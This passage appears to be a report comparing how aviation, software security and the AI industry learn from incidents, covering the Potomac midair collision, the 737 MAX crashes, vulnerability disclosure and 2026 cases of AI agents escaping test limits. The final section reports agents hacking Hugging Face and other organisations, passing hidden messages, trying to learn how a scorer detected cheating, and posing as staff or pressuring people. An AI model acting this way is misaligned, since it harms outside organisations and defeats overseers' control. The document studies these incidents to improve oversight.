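| Passes within 500 feet involving helicopters on Route 1 or 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 |
| Airline pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 |

Michigan Public (2025) reports 944,179 commercial operations in the first period, which works out to one close approach for every 62 operations. Homendy told reporters that the data came from a system the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal.

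Detection had therefore worked, and the trouble began with the analysis. The FAA and ASIAS monitored collision risk across the country, but NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains that they combined each airport's helicopter and airplane traffic into one total, so Reagan National did not stand out. Another FAA system automatically flagged 874 risky operations around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision, because they were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule. A very close pass can be within the rules, since a controller may let a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft keep clear of it by eye.

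Reports also failed to reach people who could have used them. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that they were setting off collision alarms in airliners, because their own cockpits often showed nothing. One operator changed its procedures after investigators told it about the alarms. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how routinely its pilots exceeded the route's maximum height. This fits the study of US airlines discussed earlier, which found that carriers learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

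Controllers in the tower had seen the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating that section of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that higher management did not explain to them why nothing happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charting specification reserved hotspots for movements on the ground. The FAA's rules required a review of the route chart every year, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had carried one out.

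The process failed at two points. FAA headquarters didn't recognise the risk in the data it had, and the tower, which did see the risk, had no power to revise the route. The second failure seems to me more serious for anyone designing a reporting system, since better statistics might not have helped a proposal that managers were already ignoring.

The NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the route and act on recommendations, and too much reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It also cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to tell its pilots how far off their altimeters could be. The NTSB made 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

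The board issued two urgent recommendations about Route 4 on 11 March 2025, before its final report. Three days later the FAA, which had already restricted the airspace, removed the section from its charts. The controllers had first proposed a similar change about twelve years earlier.

Hindsight may make the 15,214 close approaches look like a clearer warning than they were, because nobody can tell how unusual that number is without the same count for other busy airports. Comparing airports would require a standard definition of "too close," which the FAA does not have. The NTSB has asked the FAA to write one and to publish a database of such encounters.

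### A warning that left the fault in place

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the regulator acted within days, but a second aircraft still crashed. The first, Lion Air Flight 610, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had misreported the angle at which the wings met the air, and software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The same thing had happened on the same aircraft the day before, when a different crew switched off the motor that moves the tail's stabiliser and landed safely. Their maintenance entry left out much of what had happened, so the next crew did not get the warning.

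Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day. The directive gave operators three days to add a description of the symptoms to the flight manual, with instructions to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It did not name MCAS, but Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later. The software stayed unchanged while Boeing worked on a fix.

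For those months, safety depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding correctly within seconds. In September 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had assumed they would do so without testing how crews would cope with the several alarms one bad sensor could set off at once. An FAA analysis from December 2018, which a congressional committee later made public, had estimated about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. Because that estimate covered decades and thousands of future aircraft, it implied a small risk for the few hundred then flying, and the FAA let them continue.

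Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air crash, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew cut off the stabiliser motor as instructed but could not move the stabiliser by hand. Power to the motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. US and French investigators objected that the final Ethiopian report did not adequately address the crew's actions, including how they handled the aircraft's speed. Even if they are right, a remedy is weak if it works only when a startled crew does everything well. Indonesia published its final report on the Lion Air crash within Annex 13's twelve months, but more than seven months after the Ethiopian crash.

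Regulators then disagreed about how much evidence they needed to ground the MAX. China grounded it on 11 March, noting that both planes were new and had crashed shortly after take-off in similar ways. The same day, the FAA told other regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy. Britain, the European Union and others grounded it on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis to do so. Canada followed on 13 March, and the FAA a few hours later, citing satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site that linked the two flights.

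The return to service was even less uniform. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after changes to the software and pilot training, and the European regulator did so in January 2021 after its own review. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

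## How does software security turn a reported flaw into a fix?

A published warning about a software flaw also reaches attackers, who can then break into any system whose owner has not installed a fix. People in software security therefore argue about when to publish as well as what to change. Aviation regulators don't have to worry that someone will use a warning about a dangerous runway approach to crash planes. But software has one advantage over aviation, because a product's maker can send out corrected code within hours and the same code works on every copy.

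Specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability. It is a hazard that may sit in a product for years before anyone exploits it (uses it to break in).

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability in a free software component that reads uploaded documents. Three vendors have built the component into their hotel-booking programs, and the flaw could let an outsider read guests' records. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher tells the makers privately, gives them time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the finding.

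Two international standards describe the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders. The vendor has to publish a policy and a contact address, acknowledge reports, keep the reporter informed, and issue an advisory when there is a remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company. Engineers confirm that the flaw is real, look for its cause, check whether other products have the same flaw, then develop, test and release a fix. Afterwards they watch for problems with the fix and tell the developers what they learned. Neither standard sets a deadline for the fix. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner bodies issued similar guidance, which calls for public policies on how researchers may test products and submit and track reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure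 Programs*).

The researcher may not know which vendors use the component, so she can ask a coordinator to contact them. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, which also passes on the technical details and proposes a publication date. By default it publishes the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) found that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, and suggested that its contacts with vendors and its analysis might explain the difference.

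The flaw also gets a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number that everyone can use to refer to it. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the CVE programme since 1999 with US government funding. Authorised vendors and researchers in many countries also assign numbers, according to NIST, and CISA (2025) counted more than 460 of these numbering authorities. Because both vendors' advisories use the same number, a hotel chain that uses two of the booking programs can see that they concern one problem. NIST's National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity score, identifiers for the affected products and a class of weakness, according to the commentator at Energy Central.

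On the publication date, each vendor releases its advisory, which lists the affected versions, the possible damage and the remedy. Until a hotel installs the fix, its guests are no safer than before, and they may be less safe because more people now know about the flaw.

### Three vendors and one date

The three vendors need 30, 60 and 120 days to finish their fixes. If the researcher publishes on day 90, the third vendor's users spend 30 days with a publicly known flaw and no fix. If everyone waits until day 120, the first vendor's users get a finished fix 90 days late, and the second vendor's users get theirs 60 days late.

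Whether waiting is safer depends on how much publication raises the risk. Suppose the vendors have equal numbers of users, who face a small daily risk while the flaw is secret, since somebody else may have found it, and a higher one once it is public. Adding up the days for the three groups gives the following:

| Plan | Days at the secret risk | Days at the public risk | Safer than waiting for day 120 if publication multiplies daily risk by less than |
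|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits until day 120 | 360 | 0 | – |
| Finished fixes and details come out together on day 90 | 270 | 30 | 3 |
| Each fix comes out when ready, details on day 90 | 180 | 30 | 6 |
| The same, but the first fix reveals the flaw on day 30 | 90 | 120 | 2.25 |

The last row is a real worry because attackers can study a fix to learn what it repaired, so coordinators often ask vendors to hold finished fixes until a common release date. Nobody knows the multiple in advance, but if criminals are already exploiting the flaw widely, it is probably close to one and there is little reason to wait.

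Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019). It publishes the details 30 days after a fix becomes available to users, or on day 90 if there is no fix by then. If Project Zero applied this policy to each hotel vendor separately, it would publish the details on day 60, because the first vendor finishes on day 30. The third vendor's users would then be exposed for 60 days. A rule that is clear for a single vendor can therefore be harsh on others that share the component.

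The same thing happens when the maker of a component fixes it but the companies that build it into their products have not yet done so. Willis (2025), who leads Project Zero, calls this delay the upstream patch gap. To shorten it, the team now announces, on a trial basis, the vendor, product and deadline within a week of reporting a flaw. The early notice gives companies that use the component time to plan, but attackers also learn which product might be worth examining. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

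### Does publication speed up the fix?

Arora and colleagues tested whether disclosing flaws speeds up patching, using data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 2.37 times as likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors patched faster than others, and severe flaws got fixes sooner.

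Those 29 days would bring the third hotel vendor's fix forward from day 120 to about day 91. But the estimate is for instant disclosure, which would expose all three vendors' users from the first day. A deadline is meant to put similar pressure on vendors while giving them time to work in private, and the estimate does not directly measure how well deadlines work.

The data are also old, and the result depends on the analysis. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, used the data that Arora and colleagues had made available to plot how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws from 2001–2003 went without a patch. The raw curves did not support the popular belief that public disclosure makes vendors patch faster. The two groups of flaws may well differ in severity, so a raw comparison could mislead in either direction. Still, the 137% should be treated as one model's estimate.

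A later study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute looked at the release of exploit code, which provides a working attack and so goes further than disclosing a flaw. It examined 473 exploited vulnerabilities and found that releasing exploits before a patch was available did not make companies fix the problem faster. This comes from a press release carried by TMCnet (2020), and Kenna had a commercial interest in the subject because it sold software for prioritising fixes. But the finding is plausible, since a company cannot install a patch that its vendor has not written.

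There is reasonable evidence that the prospect of publication prompts vendors to fix flaws, but little that publishing more, or before vendors can respond, helps. Project Zero's deadline fits that evidence fairly well.

### Finished fixes that nobody installs

Even a vendor that releases a fix quickly cannot make its customers install it. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites an earlier Kenna and Cyentia analysis of almost 300 companies, in which the median time to fix a flaw after discovery was 100 days and a quarter of flaws took more than 392 days.

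*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) reports a much longer median for critical flaws, 1,668 days, or more than four and a half years. The gap between the two medians is so large that they probably measure different things. A comparison within the study is more useful. The average time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw had fallen to about 33 days by 2024, but remediation remained slow. The study attributes some of the delay to organisations that cannot easily tell which of their systems contain the flawed code. Healthcare, telecommunications and other regulated sectors were faster, presumably because of regulation, although they may also have larger security teams.

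### Choosing what to fix first

An organisation with thousands of unfixed flaws has to decide which to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, based mainly on how easily someone could exploit it and how much damage that would do. The score is a poor guide to whether anyone will try to exploit the flaw.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The original version forecast exploitation within a year of publication, and later versions forecast the next 30 days. Suppose attackers will exploit 500 of a company's 10,000 flaws. Fixing the 7,000 with the highest severity scores might catch 450 of the 500, which is 90% coverage, but only about 6% of the repairs would be needed. Fixing the 400 with the highest EPSS forecasts might catch 250, which is 50% coverage, but over 60% of the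 repairs would be needed. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) calls the share of repairs that are needed "efficiency" and suggests that smaller organisations may prefer it to coverage. One simple strategy it examined would have selected over 130,000 flaws, or 70% of all published CVEs, far more than most organisations could repair.

CISA launched its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2021. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), CISA lists a flaw only if there is clear evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy. A directive issued with the catalogue required US federal civilian agencies to fix listed flaws, typically within two to three weeks. By design, the catalogue lists a flaw only after somebody has been attacked, and it can miss targeted attacks that never become public.

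Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* points out that CISA did not penalise them for missing a deadline. The deadlines may still have helped. By CISA's own count in 2023, agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on machines exposed to the internet. Some of that difference would exist without any directive, because security teams usually hurry when they hear of real attacks. Isolating the effect of the deadlines would require comparing agencies with similar organisations that faced the same flaws but had no deadline.

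Outside government, organisations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. Most of the flaws were still open, and the median presumably leaves those out, so the true delay is longer.

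Attackers have meanwhile become faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that the time from a flaw's publication to its entry in a catalogue of exploited flaws had shrunk to days. Part of the apparent change is an artefact, because the catalogues are recent and could only list older flaws long after publication, but the finding held when the affected years were left out. It covers only exploited flaws, so it doesn't mean that attackers will exploit a typical new flaw within a week.

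In June 2026, CISA replaced its directive with a new one, citing the Verizon figures and the growing use of AI to find flaws. It also dropped an older rule that had ranked flaws by CVSS score, as Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reports. CISA (2026) now has agencies consider four things:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the public;
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue;
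- whether an attacker could automate the exploitation;
- how much control over the system the attacker would gain.

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and it must also check whether anyone has already broken in. In *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, the Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2026) reads CISA's chart as applying the three-day limit more widely, to any exploited flaw on an exposed system if attackers can automate the attack or gain full control. The deadline for other flaws is 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade.

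At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) adds that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timetable. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules, so the directive will also affect many private companies.

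### From a single flaw to a general rule

Repairing the document reader doesn't fix other components with the same kind of mistake. To find patterns across products, MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which Tweakers' *Beheer van CVE-bugs komt in gevaar door verlopen contract met Mitre Corporation* describes as a catalogue of the underlying types of error. For instance, thousands of CVE records can point to the single CWE entry for programs that fail to check their input properly.

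Once many flaws fall into one class, people can write a rule against the class. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework recommends that developers look for the root cause of each flaw, compare causes over time, search their other code for the same mistake, and change how they write software so that the mistake is less likely to recur. For the document reader, the rule might be that all uploads must pass through one well-tested checking routine.

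Such rules can have a large effect when they remove the opportunity for a mistake. For example, errors in how programs handle memory have long been one of the most common sources of serious flaws, and some programming languages prevent most of them automatically. After Google's Android developers began writing most of their new code in these languages, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, by Google's count. Google reported that the number of memory flaws also fell, so their share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common.

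All of this works because engineers can point to a mistake in the code. They often cannot number or patch an AI model's misbehaviour in the same way, partly because they cannot point to a coding mistake that caused it.

### What the Log4j review added

In late November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba privately reported a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. The flaw could let an attacker take control of a machine. The volunteers who maintained Log4j were still preparing to release a fix when details became public on 9 December, and attacks followed quickly.

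The Log4j flaw was the first case for the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government had just created and modelled partly on the NTSB's aviation accident investigators. The board had 15 members from government and industry. Its July 2022 report drew on information from nearly 80 organisations and people and made 19 recommendations.

Each vendor could find and fix Log4j in its own products, while the board could compare experiences across vendors. It found that many organisations did not know where to look because they had no list of the software components they used. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board also traced the flaw to a feature added in 2013. It concluded that a review by people trained in secure coding might have caught the flaw, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j had few resources for that. The board therefore recommended component inventories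 and support for open-source maintainers as well as patching. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

The board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and exploitation seemed lower than many experts had predicted. It could not be certain, because most victims had no duty to report an attack. The board also could not compel evidence and depended on companies to cooperate.

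The board went on to review a group of young hackers called Lapsus$ and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies, and they never published a report on that case. Unlike the NTSB, which is a permanent agency established by law, the board was created by executive order, and a department could dismiss all its members in a day.

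Two members of Congress proposed a replacement on 18 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes their bill, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to look for the root causes of major incidents and recommend changes. The board would have no regulatory power, and Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* notes that nobody would face liability because of its findings. A majority of its members would have to vote for each investigation. The bill would establish the board in law but place it inside CISA, which could be awkward if an investigation had to examine CISA's own advice.

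### One catalogue with one funder

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract for the CVE programme was about to end. CISA extended it at the last minute for 11 months, according to Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding*. A lapse would have left existing CVE numbers intact but could have stopped people from agreeing on new ones. CISA has since said that funding will continue, but even the programme's own board cannot see the terms, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*.

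The scare prompted a debate about who should run the catalogue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a successor that several countries would fund and govern. CISA wants to keep the programme and argues that private operators would have conflicts of interest. That objection has less force against an international body than against a company. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the programme's supporters in Congress planned to write CISA's role into law. By August, CISA officials were warning against rules too rigid to let the programme adapt.

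The European Union has its own vulnerability database, but it would not be much of a substitute yet. It is built on CVE identifiers, and *Certifying Ghosts* found that all but four of the 1,632 records in its list of exploited flaws came from the American KEV catalogue. Fully separate catalogues would protect against the loss of one funder, but they could also give the same flaw several names, which would weaken the agreement that shared identifiers make possible.

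The number of reported flaws is growing too. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were about a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. By 18 September 2026, the CVE programme had published more than 67,000 records that year, or about 257 a day. SC Media names AI models that can find vulnerabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as one cause. As with near misses, a higher count may mean that people are finding more of the existing flaws, which improves security if somebody can fix them.

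It is doubtful that security teams can currently keep up with the flaws reported to them. If a vendor's team can check 20 reports a week and the number arriving rises by a third, from 18 to 24, it will have a backlog of about 200 reports after a year. Teams also have to check convincing AI-generated reports of flaws that don't exist. An expert quoted in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) said that some flaws get a CVE number almost at once while others wait weeks or months. NIST has had a backlog in its vulnerability database since early 2024.

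CISA published a plan in September 2026 to shift the CVE programme's focus from growth to quality. The plan lists possible measures, such as how often records need correcting, but sets no targets or deadlines (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, says the plan leaves out the most important problem, which is that a growing share of new records lack a machine-readable product identifier. Without one, a hotel's scanning software may be unable to match a record to the booking program on the hotel's server.

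### A 24-hour deadline in Europe

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. The requirement covers products with digital elements, from smartwatches to computer programs, and applies to small companies and to products already on the market.

Suppose one of the hotel vendors learns on 1 October that thieves are exploiting the document reader in its program. It must send an early warning by 2 October and a fuller notification by 4 October. If a fix is available on 20 October, the final report is due 14 days later, on 3 November. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The vendor must also tell affected users. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026), the deadlines are counted from when the manufacturer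 is reasonably certain that exploitation has occurred, so the vendor has a short time to check a rumour before they start.

The researcher's original report would not have triggered the Act's reporting deadline, because the Act does not require anyone to report a flaw without evidence of exploitation. Most coordinated disclosure can therefore continue as before. The Act also excludes software that people use only through a browser, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). It would therefore probably cover an AI agent that customers install on their own machines but not a chatbot on a website.

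Manufacturers file through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national response team, which passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. Officials in many countries may then hold details of a flaw that has no fix. Security experts objected to this while the law was being prepared, because a leak would give attackers a list of flaws to exploit. The first team may delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). How well this protects users will depend on how readily the national teams delay reports.

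The new system mostly collects evidence of past attacks. The Act also provides for voluntary reports of near misses and unexploited flaws, but the website will accept them only in a later phase, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

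## What happened after AI agents broke their limits in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, and had tried to cut them off from the internet. Over the next few months, other developers, governments and outside researchers found more cases of agents acting on systems outside their tasks. These cases show how well the AI industry handles such events, from detecting them to checking the repairs.

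### Three warnings before the break-in

The agents had crossed limits well before July. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents in its training runs began leaving notes for one another in May, in a shared internal store of software packages. By 26 May, some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

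On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research systems. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were passing messages through the package store, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the store. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store.

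By the day after this third warning, OpenAI had rebuilt the store, withdrawn the password that many agents shared, blocked the routes they had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

OpenAI had detected the problem three times, but according to the company, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. Their repair addressed particular flaws in the store but left in place a large group of agents that could cooperate to find new ones. The June decision resembles that of the FAA staff who reviewed hundreds of flagged operations near Reagan National and classified none as a near collision. Both decisions look worse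 in hindsight, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts had led to nothing. Still, agents taking over an internal system can't have been routine, and probably justified a pause of more than two days.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines, and copied four private code repositories, some passwords and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July and had already told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible.

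The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. On 19 July, another alert went off at OpenAI, and responders began stopping the tests within six hours. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords because its intruder had stolen them, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

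Hugging Face therefore noticed and ended the break-in a week before OpenAI knew about it. Each company held evidence that the other needed. OpenAI found its evidence partly by luck, because the alert of 19 July came from agents attacking its own systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to recognise them.

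### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

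They also changed the accepted explanation of the attack. Platformer recounts that people had previously believed the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. But the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed their motive.

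For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records of agent runs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps and asked for more data, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records from a broader search. To check coverage, they traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

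According to the version of the report published by Redwood Research, the agreement with OpenAI excluded several topics, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned fixes were adequate. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the first warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

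Wijk and colleagues say that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting choices. An airline can't choose which weeks of its history the NTSB examines, and it has no right to edit the NTSB's report. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

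This left OpenAI to investigate the root causes. It found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that at least one training run had rewarded a model for probing systems outside its task, and that such probing became more common as the run went on.

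Both explanations are plausible. The first calls for removing impossible tasks from tests, and the second for changing what training rewards. METR says a full investigation should check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures deal with the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Other companies search their records

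After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 hacking test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that one break-in reached a database with several hundred rows, and that in another a harmful program ran on 15 real machines. A spot check of 10,000 random runs would have had a 64% chance of missing all six.

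At least one incident had a cause much like that of the hotel case. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers, had invented a target company whose name matched a real web domain, and the test machines had internet access. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its staff normally check for such matches but missed this one because the domain was little known. Most runs stayed inside the simulation.

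On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test by Irregular and hacked another company. Irregular called it the same problem that Anthropic had described a week earlier. On 18 September, after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, again in Irregular's tests. These dates come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

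All three developers used the same contractor, so counting these as separate failures would overstate how many different things went wrong. It also means that one correction could protect several developers at once. If anyone at Google or Irregular noticed the May break-ins when they happened, they could have warned Irregular's other customers weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Governments and outside researchers made some cases public. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had seen no personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found failed attempts to hack a US Education Department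 website and Canada's national archive. It linked the US case to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI, but could not confidently do so for the Canadian case.

Other researchers found about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written on an old German-language wiki. OpenAI had apparently meant the agents to read the internet but not write on it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* treats this as separate from the Hugging Face attack, and notes that only OpenAI has the agents' reasoning, which would reveal much more about their motives. Outsiders can detect an event from its traces, but they usually need the developer's records to find out why it happened.

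### New escapes after the July announcement

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began hacking tests in which agents acted against real people and organisations. The tests ran from 25 to 28 July. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding of 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts, none of them successful and none known to have caused harm. AISI told the software platform GitHub before publishing its account. It also planned a review by METR, and the two were still discussing the scope.

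The AISI figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, even though it looks thousands of times higher. AISI counted failed attempts and tested only two challenges, while Anthropic reported actual break-ins across a wide range of runs.

On 23 October, Anthropic published its own review of what appears to be the same AISI test. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a person into accepting malicious software. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people. A protocol that relies on correcting an agent partway through a task would therefore be weak. Anthropic added that its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

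Another OpenAI model escape occurred on 20 September, less than a month after the company published its plan of action. The blogger thezvi reports in *What Also Happened* that OpenAI's most advanced model got out of its test environment, and that the company paused the model until it could fix the problem. He complains that OpenAI buried the news in a Friday announcement, but thinks it now responds much faster and takes incidents more seriously.

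The next known case came in October. Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation company, told agents to get the official answers to maths problems that did not exist, and never to give up. About 40 agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes maths tests for AI. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic on their own and set up a decoy and a way for the agents to send messages. In three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, posing as Epoch employees in some of them, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Trajectory says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this.

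Trajectory then pointed the agents at a copy of the site, but they recognised the copy and returned to the live site twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in all and says the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

OpenAI's August report had already linked impossible tasks to agents leaving their limits. Trajectory set an impossible task anyway, apparently on purpose, which is reasonable if the agents can't reach anyone else's systems. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory had also lost some oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch responded by proposing that evaluators, at minimum, get consent from anyone whose systems a test may touch, watch the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards. Active monitoring might have stopped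 the agents after the first visit, and asking for consent would have let Epoch prepare or refuse.

### How long the public waited

The table lists the cases in the order they happened. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts by the Associated Press and the companies described above.

| Incident | Happened | Noticed | Affected party told | Made public | Days from first action to publication |
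|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | – | – | 18 Sep | 110–140 |
| Unidentified agents, Canada's national archive | 28 May and 9 Jun | – | 28 Sep | 28 Sep | 123 |
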